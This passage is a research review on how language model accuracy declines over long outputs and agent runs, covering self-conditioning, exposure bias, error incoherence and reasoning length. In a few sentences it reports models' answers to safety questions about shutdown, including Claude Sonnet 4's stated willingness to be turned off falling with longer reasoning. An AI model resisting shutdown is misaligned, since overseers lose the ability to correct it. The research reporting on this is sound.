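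Newer methods leave out doubtful claims wherever they occur instead of cutting off the end. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer mainly on the reliable steps. To create the training examples, they checked the claims in each step with a search engine and had GPT-5 revise the answer accordingly.

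Luo and colleagues measured the results with a score that combines factual precision with the number of correct facts, so a model can't do well by writing very little. Across five benchmarks, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5 to 71.8, with the largest gain on biographies (48.2 to 61.1). A baseline that trained the same model to decline questions it was likely to get wrong scored 24.2, because it left out so much useful information. They didn't report accuracy by position, so it's unclear whether their method flattens the decline or improves the whole answer equally.

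### Where exhaustion can't be the cause

The main evidence for facts exhaustion comes from one model, GPT-4o, writing at most 500 words, and only the autocorrelation test included other models. Zhao and colleagues note that their experiments require a model that follows length instructions well. Exhaustion could be much worse at several thousand words because there is less left to add, but the other explanations also predict more trouble at that length.

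The explanation is also weaker when the user fixes the order of the facts. In the five-question test by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, the model couldn't start with what it knew best, yet accuracy still fell from one question to the next. They suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on the model. Some of the later questions may have been harder, but not all of them were. In an example about the Punic Wars, the first question was when the first war took place, and the fifth was what Hannibal famously crossed Italy with. The answer to the fifth, war elephants, is probably the best-known fact of the five.

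Summaries are a partial exception because the source supplies all the facts, but a model can still run out of important points and end with vague or doubtful ones. Fiction may be similar, since a model can make up facts about an invented world but still run out of ideas, which might be why some long stories become repetitive.

The running-total test, Kutomanov's word replacements and McMillan's rule for the coding agent require no stored facts. Performance still fell in all three, although not in every coding task, so running out of facts can't be the only cause of decline.

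## Do earlier mistakes cause later ones, or is length enough?

If exposure bias causes the decline, a long response with no mistakes so far should stay accurate, because the model has no errors of its own to build on. If attention dilution or training-length mismatch causes it, accuracy should fall anyway. Researchers can test this by editing what a model has already written, keeping the length the same, and measuring how accurately it completes the next step.

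### Three turns of the running total

Sinha and colleagues ran this test with their running-total task. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, because the prompt supplies the dictionary and each message names the word to look up. The main experiment covered four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three of Google's Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion). The models had to reply with only the total and no written reasoning.

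Here are three turns in which the model makes one mistake:

| Turn | Word | Value | True total | Model's total | Total correct? | Change correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | No | No |
| 3 | brain | −45 | 12 | 22 | No | Yes |

At turn 2, the model should have subtracted 31 from 88 to get 57, but it wrote 67. At turn 3, it correctly subtracted 45 from 67. Every later total will be 10 too high unless another mistake cancels the first.

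Step accuracy counts turn 3 as correct because it measures only the change from the previous total. The falling curve in this study therefore reflects new mistakes, not old ones carried forward. However, this measure also penalises corrections. If the model had written the true total of 12 at turn 3, the change would have been −55 instead of −45 and would have counted as wrong.

Models were nearly perfect over many turns when they did only one part of the task, either looking up values or adding two numbers. When they kept a running total of numbers given to them directly, their accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

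### Histories with a chosen error rate

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any drop since turn 1 must come from the length of the conversation. If accuracy at turn 100 also depends on the share of wrong answers, the mistakes must matter too, because the number of turns is the same.

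Length and earlier mistakes both reduced accuracy. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when their history was entirely correct. This drop shrank as models got larger, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. But even their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

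Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it is a side effect of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals works like a set of examples of doing the task badly, and larger models are better at following examples.

This result is the strongest evidence for exposure bias in current models, because the experiment varied only the mistakes. But 100 turns of one word and one number probably come to only a few thousand tokens, so it doesn't rule out an effect of length in much longer outputs.

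The experiment also doesn't show how much of the natural decline comes from self-conditioning, which depends on how strongly a model reacts to the few mistakes it makes by itself. Suppose that at each turn

chance of a mistake = e + b × (share of earlier turns that were wrong)

where e is the error rate with a clean history and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is below 1, the chance of a mistake rises towards e / (1 − b). For e = 2%, the averages over many runs would be:

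| Strength of feedback (b) | Turn 100 | Turn 1,000 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 12% | 20% |

With moderate feedback, the error rate doubles and then levels off, and most of the rise comes early. With strong feedback, it is still rising after 1,000 turns. Measuring b requires histories with realistic error rates of a few per cent, because a model may react quite differently to a history that is half wrong.

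### Reasoning, self-checking and shorter histories

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for being right, not for continuing the text in the most likely way. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

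The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so the models must have recalculated the total from the list of words, which was still in the conversation. This way of avoiding self-conditioning works only if the input contains everything needed to start again.

Other remedies did less:

- Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step didn't remove the effect, even when a program had written the earlier reasoning.
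- Prompting models to recheck the previous total at each turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes while rechecking.
- Taking a majority vote over several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3 12B considerably, and the fewer turns remained, the longer it stayed accurate. This works only because each new total in the task depends on just the last total and the new word, so the model didn't need the deleted turns. Deleting turns both removes old mistakes and shortens the context, so the result doesn't show which of the two matters.

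In another task, removing part of the history severely hurt performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit code. The computation took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, but another 71 runs never produced an answer. If mistakes were equally likely at every call, 21 out of 34 would mean an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. In the runs that went wrong, the model typically passed on a wrong number, which made every later value wrong too.

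When the software deleted the model's reasoning from earlier turns, success collapsed. It also collapsed, usually within the first 24 calls, when Pai and Xian moved exactly the same text from the reasoning to the visible replies. Lost information can't explain the second collapse, since the text was still in the context. The model may depend on its notes being in the same place as they were during training.

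### How many steps in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words in one message and asked only for the final sum. They searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This test is closer to a single long response, because a reasoning model writes all the intermediate totals itself. The last column gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each result if the model never repaired a mistake.

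| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Newer models have replaced all four. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed on lists of more than six words.

The test scores only the final sum, so it can't show whether later steps were less accurate than earlier ones. A model could also learn to add many numbers at once instead of one after another, so the researchers repeated the test with two-by-two matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel. The pattern was similar, and without reasoning the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

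They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading notes on failed agent runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA (research questions), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) looked like self-conditioning. These figures are only suggestive, since an agent may repeat its mistakes because the task is still too hard for it, not because of the earlier mistakes.

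### A ledger of 400 steps

The running total measures several abilities with one number. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored them separately. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, received 400 records, one per message. Each record contained a four-character code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in the history. Serval ran the test 20 times on each of two machines.

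The count was correct in all 8,000 replies on both machines. On the first machine, the model got the code or the sum wrong in about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps throughout. It clearly got worse only at recognizing duplicates, where its error rate rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

But recognising duplicates also gets harder as the ledger grows. A code can repeat after 300 steps only late in the run, when the model has many more codes to confuse. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so position by itself made no visible difference. Much of the rise came from false alarms, where the model reported a new code as a duplicate, which increased from one in the first half to 39 in the second.

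Serval recounted the duplicate errors using only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, and the rate still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. The numbers are small, and Serval chose this analysis after seeing the data, but the result suggests that a longer history can be enough to cause errors when the model has to search through it.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model lost count in all 20 runs on both machines, while its accuracy on codes and sums barely changed. The software removed each block after use, so at step 100 the context was about 6,700 tokens, compared with 5,900 without the block. The undisturbed runs later grew far beyond 6,700 tokens without any counting errors, so length can't be the main reason the model lost count. The block may have caused the errors by separating the model's last count from the next one, but the experiment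 doesn't establish this.

Text meant to help the model did no better than irrelevant text. A list of the codes seen so far reduced duplicate errors but made the model lose count in every run, usually much earlier than the irrelevant text did. Repeating the rules before each record made it lose count in six of eight runs on one machine, and all eight had a duplicate error within the first 25 steps. This result is a reason to be cautious about McMillan's untested proposal that software should repeat a coding agent's rules during a session.

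### A mistake that spreads without causing new ones

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to a single count at around step 100 and let the model continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high between 16 and 20 steps later.

This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new counting mistakes by the step-accuracy measure. It correctly added one to the previous count each time, as the task required, so one wrong number carried forward into later counts. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

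Serval also tested whether a reminder could protect the count from the irrelevant text. Each version had 20 runs of 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a wrong count | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the reminder | 19 | 43% |
| The correct count, once, after the first mistake | 15 | 21% |
| The correct count, before every record | 0 | 0% |

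In five of the 15 runs that received a single reminder, the model never returned to the correct count. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and most real systems don't have such a program.

Serval's results and those of Sinha and colleagues both show that models rely heavily on their own earlier output, whether or not it is right, and that larger models make fewer errors when given a clean history. In the later part of the ledger, Qwen3-32B made duplicate errors on about 0.05% of steps, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3-8B.

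An 8-billion-parameter model kept an accurate count for 400 steps, while one four times as large lost its running total within 15 turns. These results are compatible because adding one is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it. Serval also planted only one mistake, while Sinha and colleagues filled the history with them. A single mistake might only carry forward into later answers, while many might cause new mistakes, but neither study tested both on the same task.

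### Independent steps in one long output

When each step is a separate problem, a mistake in one step can't carry over into later ones. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, asked a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve 64 unrelated multiplications in one response of up to 49,152 tokens. Its accuracy fell steadily, to below 5% on the last problems.

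They then cut the text every 2,048 tokens and let the model continue from the question and a short record of its progress. Accuracy stayed above 60% throughout. Keeping just the last 256 tokens raised the overall score from 46.9% to 74.0%, and a summary from a specially trained model raised it to 82.2%.

Cao and Xie conclude that the length of the context causes the decline, since the later problems don't depend on the earlier ones. That is plausible for such a small model, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Cutting the text shortens the context, but it also removes earlier wrong answers. Those answers could cause self-conditioning even if no later problem uses them, because a list of bad answers could be enough to encourage more. Cao and Xie also counted problems the model never reached as wrong, and without cuts the model tended to stop making progress, so some of the collapse may be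 missing answers.

### Does the next step depend on the mistake?

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of one mistake leading to another. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9,677 is prime. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 isn't prime, and claimed that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately about the false claims in their justifications, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67%. The models therefore made many of these claims despite having the knowledge to reject them. Asking them to reason before answering greatly reduced the number of wrong answers.

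No true explanation can support a wrong answer to a question like this, but when Zhao and colleagues gave a biography a false opening, the rest could still be true, and mostly was. Leaving out facts may also have prevented some conflicts. The later sentences contained 58.6 facts on average after a false opening, compared with 60.4 after a true one.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that false claims in long factual answers cause more false claims, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. In Qwen3 models without reasoning, an unsupported claim raised the chance that the next claim was unsupported from 74% to about 80% (1.08 times) in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and from 29% to about 50% (1.71 times) in the 8-billion-parameter model.

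Chakrabarti's ratios conflict less with the biography results than they seem to. In GPT-4o's biographies, a false fact also raised the risk that the next one would be false, but only briefly. The ratios concern only neighbouring claims, so they don't show that errors build up over a whole response.

Topic difficulty may also explain part of the ratios, as it may explain the momentum between answers in the five-question test. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis on responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. But this set can include both a response that is 10% wrong and one that is 90% wrong, so it still mixes easy and hard topics. Larger models could show a stronger effect simply because they know some topics well and others badly, while the smallest model gets most claims wrong on nearly every topic.

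Chakrabarti also tried to change what happened after the first false claim. A stronger model checked each upcoming token, and the software made tokens less likely when the two models disagreed unusually strongly about them. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% across six models. The method keeps the average disagreement between the two models constant, but it still uses the stronger model's judgement of every token, which might have helped just as much in a response with no earlier mistake. Replacing the first false claim with a true one would test more directly whether earlier mistakes cause later ones.

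In ordinary conversations, models sometimes carry their own mistakes forward. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a model to review 150 real conversations and found that earlier replies had distorted later ones in about 14% of turns. In one case, a made-up fact about a novel kept reappearing.

### One mistake or many

Even one mistake can do great harm if it concerns the problem the model is working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told the models to check these before writing their own. The table shows accuracy on 132 graduate-level science questions, chosen because strong open models answered them correctly only some of the time.

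| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 66.8% | 49.4% | 37.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% | 35.7% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% | 34.2% | 23.3% |

In all three models, the first wrong draft lowered accuracy more than the second did. GPT-5's accuracy fell much less, by at most about six percentage points on any of four small sets of competition mathematics problems. Telling models that the draft was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts also resembled the wrong draft in structure, so the draft affected their method as well as their final answer.

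These results limit how broadly we can apply the finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning. In the running-total task, a reasoning model can ignore its earlier answers and recalculate from the words, but here the model is instructed to read a wrong draft that contains a full argument about the question. Long reasoning often contains similar abandoned attempts, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that these could also mislead a model, though they didn't test this.

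Models can also repeat earlier mistakes exactly. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. More than 75% of their own wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes. With four options and one wrong answer already shown, picking a wrong option at random would repeat it about a third of the time. The paper also suggests that a longer series of mistakes can override what a model initially knew.

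### An experiment that would decide

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with enough neutral text to keep the history at its original length. Later results improved, worsened or stayed the same, depending on the model, the task and the reply. Earlier output therefore affects later results through more than its length, and it can help as well as harm. But the replacement removed correct content along with the mistakes, so the effect of the mistakes alone remains unknown.

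A more decisive test would use several hundred unrelated questions in random order, with answers that a program can check. The model would write only the answers, in one response. At chosen positions, researchers would copy the text so far, edit the copies and have the model answer the same next question from each one:

| Version of the text so far | Mistakes in it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | The model's own | Full |
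| Repaired | None | Full |
| One mistake | One, in a recent answer | Full |
| Shortened | The same share as in the untouched text | A tenth |

If earlier mistakes cause the whole decline, the repaired version should be as accurate as the start of the response. If length causes it, repairing the text should make no difference, and the shortened version should recover even though it still contains mistakes. The version with one mistake would show whether a single error is enough. For results in between,

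share of decline due to mistakes = (repaired − untouched) / (start − untouched)

where each term is an accuracy. If accuracy is 98% at the start, 78% late in the untouched text and 93% in the repaired text, mistakes account for 15 of the 20 points lost, or 75%.

Researchers would then repeat the test with steps that build on each other, updating every later total after each repair. They would also repeat it with factual prose, replacing false claims with true ones of the same length. They would need outputs of tens of thousands of tokens, because strong models barely decline over 100 short turns when the history contains no mistakes. The answer will probably vary by task. Mistakes likely account for most of the decline when a strong model without reasoning builds each short step on the last, and length likely accounts for more of it when a model has to search through everything it has already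 read and written.

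## Do larger models and reasoning training remove the decline?

Sinha and colleagues found that very large models stay almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns if their history contains no mistakes, and that written reasoning stops old mistakes from causing new ones. One interpretation is that the decline is a defect of earlier models, and that scale and reinforcement learning are removing it. Another is that better models still decline, but only in longer outputs or in ways that average accuracy doesn't reveal.

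The evidence is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, keeps finding that new models can complete longer software tasks. But Cao and colleagues found that in prose, entropy rises over a long text almost as much for larger models as for smaller ones.

Both views can be true of the same model. Suppose an old model gets 1% of steps wrong in the first half of a task and 5% in the second, while a new model gets 0.01% and 0.05% wrong. On a task of 100 steps, the old model makes about three errors and the new one almost none, so the new model's decline is hardly noticeable. On a task of 10,000 steps, the new model also makes about three errors, and five-sixths of them come in the second half, as they did for the old model at 100 steps.

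### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Models may also fail in a different way as their outputs get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and measured how far they made the same mistake each time. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the error from individual attempts differing from that average. Error-incoherence is 0% if the model always fails in the same way and 100% if its errors average out completely.

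Their coding measure gives the simplest example. Suppose two models each write a program 30 times, and ten automatic tests check every version. Model A passes the same six tests every time. Model B passes each of the ten tests in 60% of its attempts. For a test with pass rate p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so the averages over the ten tests are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
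| Error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% |

In this example, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test the model has just failed. That chance is 0% for model A and 60% for model B.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench) and safety questions, such as whether the model objects to being shut down. For multiple-choice questions, they used a KL-divergence version of the formula, and two other versions gave similar results. The attempts at each science question used ten different sets of examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from changes in the prompt.

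Error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning. On the software problems, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

This comparison mixes length with difficulty, because the questions that drew the longest reasoning were also the ones the models most often got wrong.

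### Shorter and longer attempts at the same question

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question at the median amount of reasoning for that question, so the shorter and longer halves covered the same questions. They split the software attempts in the same way, by number of actions. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, while accuracy was nearly the same. The longer attempts behaved a little less like model A and a little more like model B than the shorter ones did.

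Each half has only about 15 attempts per question, and the researchers found that the estimates took about 30 to settle. But both halves have this shortage, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

The LessWrong forum post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers another explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. The questions themselves would then make the answers in the longer half more varied, whatever the model. Uncertainty could also cause the extra length, if a model that switches between two answers writes more before it settles on one.

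The results for reasoning budgets also suggest that length isn't the cause. When Hägele and colleagues raised the budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If writing more made errors less consistent, a bigger budget should have raised error-incoherence. However, a bigger budget may also encourage a model to check its work, which could hide some harm from length.

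These results don't measure how quality changes over the course of a response. The study scores the outcome of each attempt, so a long attempt that failed may have gone wrong in its first sentence or its last. Replying to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post by the LessWrong user RobertM, one of the study's researchers said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure. The researcher distinguished this from how strongly errors within a single transcript are related, which the study did not examine.

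A rise in error-incoherence isn't necessarily a fall in quality either. RobertM's post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as highly incoherent despite making almost no errors. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, replied that the measure is meant to separate the type of error from the amount. That is useful for predicting how an AI system will fail, but measuring a decline in quality requires the amount.

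### Does size make errors more consistent?

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of general-knowledge questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. RobertM argues that the paper overstates this result, because error-incoherence fell with size in Google's Gemma 3 models on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein calls the link between error-incoherence and task length "extremely robust" and the link with model size complex. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, which seems fair.

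The study did measure one process step by step. Hägele and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by moving downhill in small steps. Training used teacher forcing, so each step started on the correct path. In the test, the models took 2,048 steps, each starting where their previous step had ended.

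Error-incoherence rose in every model as the steps went on. In smaller models it levelled off once they lost the path and stalled, while larger models followed the path for longer. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models were better at heading for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

This experiment rules out two of the explanations for decline. Each model received only its current position as input, so its context never grew and its attention to a prompt could not shrink. The training paths were 4,096 steps long, twice the length of the test. Exposure bias is therefore the most likely reason the models left the path. Larger models failed later, as the second view predicts, but the largest is thousands of times smaller than a chatbot's model.

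### When the model chooses how long to reason

In raw figures, longer reasoning can appear to lead to many more wrong answers. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' solutions to a set of mathematics problems into tenths by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short solutions and fell to 44.4% in the longest tenth. For two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy was roughly the same at every length.

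The longest tenth probably contains many of the hardest problems. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead compared attempts at the same question and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model got right only some of the time, where accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct answer and lower for much shorter or longer attempts. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at almost any length.

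Even then, a long attempt may be long because it has already gone wrong, as *Re²* found. To account for this, Wang and Reid (2026) paired attempts at the same problem that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other, in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* Before pairing, the correlation between length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B was −0.252. After pairing, the link almost disappeared. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer attempt was right only 0.5 percentage points less often on competition mathematics. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), the longer attempt was right 1.9 points more often.

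Wang and Reid also found that where the longer attempt won, its extra text more often included checks, such as putting the answer back into the equation. Restating or elaborating a point made no difference. Their pairs leave out attempts that grew long because the model abandoned its plan, so the result is mostly about wordiness. It is still good evidence that extra length by itself does little harm, at least in mathematics solutions of this kind.

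Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are. They had models attempt each question five times and ranked the attempts by length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in the shortest attempts to 30% in the longest. Longer attempts were also less accurate on logic puzzles, where they contained more second-guessing and untested possibilities.

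Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out the problem, so the tasks are not typical. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer.

### When someone else sets the length

Researchers can avoid the problem of hard questions and early mistakes by setting how much a model reasons. Gema and colleagues did this by requesting different lengths of reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens in some tests. DeepSeek-R1's large drop on the fruit questions disappeared, which suggests that its longest attempts had been long because it had already gone wrong. But Claude Opus 4's accuracy still fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%, while that of OpenAI's o3 remained fairly steady.

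Asking Claude Opus 4 for more reasoning lowered its accuracy, but length may not be the only reason. The prompts included phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink", which could lead a model to treat a trivial question as a trick question.

The same method changed answers to some safety questions. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be turned off fell from 60% with little reasoning to 47% with the most. The share rose from 72% to 76% in o3 and hardly changed in DeepSeek-R1. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

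A cruder method is to add the word "Wait" whenever a model is about to stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that accuracy rose and then fell as the model continued. It attributes much of the early gain to more varied answers, not better reasoning. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the same method sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and models often switched back and forth between answers. A model that has finished a problem has little useful to add, so these experiments may exaggerate the harm from reasoning that a model does without being made to continue.

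Most developers instead offer effort settings, which leave the stopping point to the model. *GIM* (2026) tested recent models on problems that combine several kinds of thinking and found that higher settings clearly helped. From low to high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.92 on a logarithmic scale of ability and GPT-5.4 gained 0.62. On the simplest version of such a scale, a gain of 0.92 would raise a 50% chance of success to about 72%.

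More effort may help mainly by letting the model finish. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that accuracy on hard problems kept rising as the token limit increased to 32,000 and beyond, even though longer reasoning was less often correct on most of its tests. Attempts that hit the limit were the least accurate. A higher limit can therefore improve results even if much of the extra text is useless.

The benefit can also run out. *SciΠvot* (2026) tests whether models can make a lead scientist's decisions at turning points in research projects. Four of five recent models did better at maximum effort than at low effort, but the fifth, Sol, fell from 36.1% to 29.2%. The researchers also had all five models review their own medium-effort answers twice, with no hint about which were wrong:

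| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 422 | 264 |
| Right answers spoiled | 302 | 305 |
| Average accuracy afterwards (39.2% before) | 44.0% | 42.3% |

These figures imply about 2,500 answers in total. If so, the first review turned 31% of the right answers into wrong ones and the second 28%, while the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 28% to 19%. Accuracy dropped because the models had fewer mistakes left that they could fix, but kept changing right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate.

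### Losing a correct answer along the way

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after every step and made them answer at once, to see where a right answer gets lost. They counted it as harmful overthinking when a model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. They tested five models that reason about images, then checked that the problem also occurs in text-only models such as Qwen3.

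Models often reached a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one as they kept reasoning. On MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, the model R1-VL got 26.2% right without reasoning and 52.8% after its full reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had stopped at its first correct answer each time. Simpler rules for stopping early saved text but didn't prevent the losses, because nobody can identify the first correct answer without already knowing the solution.

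The 68.5% overstates how much the model knew, because a model that guesses independently at five points on a four-option question will be right at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that losses were more common on questions without options, where lucky guesses are rare, than on multiple-choice questions (24% against 11%). This suggests guessing isn't the whole explanation, although the questions without options may also have been harder.

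This is closer to a measurement by position than a comparison of long and short attempts. But it counts only right answers that turn wrong, and reasoning also turns wrong answers right. For R1-VL, the gains far outweighed the losses. Later reasoning can therefore include more and more harmful steps while the final answer still improves on average.

### Frontier models and machines with more stages

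Most of these results come from 2025 models or small open ones. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models released in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In one task, the model saw a picture of a chain-reaction machine with 4 to 13 stages, such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws, then wrote a program to build the machine in 3D software and set it in motion. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored each stage from 0 to 10 for whether it worked and set off the next, and Peng and colleagues averaged these scores.

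| System | Average score over all lengths | As the number of stages grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 5.25 | Smallest decline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4.08 | Gradual fall, to about a fifth at 13 stages |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 2.47 | Gradual fall, to about a fifth at 13 stages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 1.84 | Sharp drop at around five stages |

Some decline is automatic, because a chain reaction stops at its first broken link. If every link has an 80% chance of working and all stages after a break score zero, the average score is 59% of the maximum with four stages and 29% with 13. But this effect alone can't push the 13-stage average below 4/13, or 31%, of the four-stage average, however unreliable the links are. Two of the systems fell to about a fifth of their four-stage average, so if the judge scored this way, their links must have been less reliable in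 the longer machines. Crashes don't explain this for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, since all its programs ran.

Longer machines may simply be harder to design. With thirteen parts to fit together in one space, even the first link could be less reliable than in a machine with four. Peng and colleagues compare whole machines, not early and late stages of the same machine. Even comparing stages wouldn't directly show decline by position in the model's output, because a stage that moves late needn't come late in the program.

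Both models did more than twice as well in Codex CLI and Claude Code, coding agents that let a model run its program and revise it. GPT-6 Astra's lead in Codex CLI may come partly from the fact that GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI also assembled the reference animations for this task. But this pairing also declined least in a second task, where the model received a list of parts but no picture. In that task, by eight stages, GPT-6 Astra scored below 1 without the agent.

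The other five models averaged at most 0.15 in the picture task, so their scores could barely fall as the machines got longer. Only the strongest models built short machines well enough for a decline to be visible, which fits the view that as models improve, the decline appears on longer tasks. The smaller decline in Codex CLI shows that the decline can also shrink at a given length, but that improvement came from the software around the model, with no change to the model's size or training.

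## Evaluating agents that produce long trajectories

Agents can now work on a single task for hours, and their trajectories (the full sequence of outputs, actions and tool results) can run to thousands of steps. Runs that long are expensive to test, so evaluators may test short ones and extrapolate. How well this works depends on whether the hazard rate, the chance of failing at a step given no earlier failure, rises or falls during a run.

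### What a short test can predict

Suppose agent A has a hazard of 1% at every step, while agent B's hazard starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard at step 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Hazard at step 100 | 1% | 2.98% |
| Success over 10 steps | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| Success over 100 steps | 37% | 13% |

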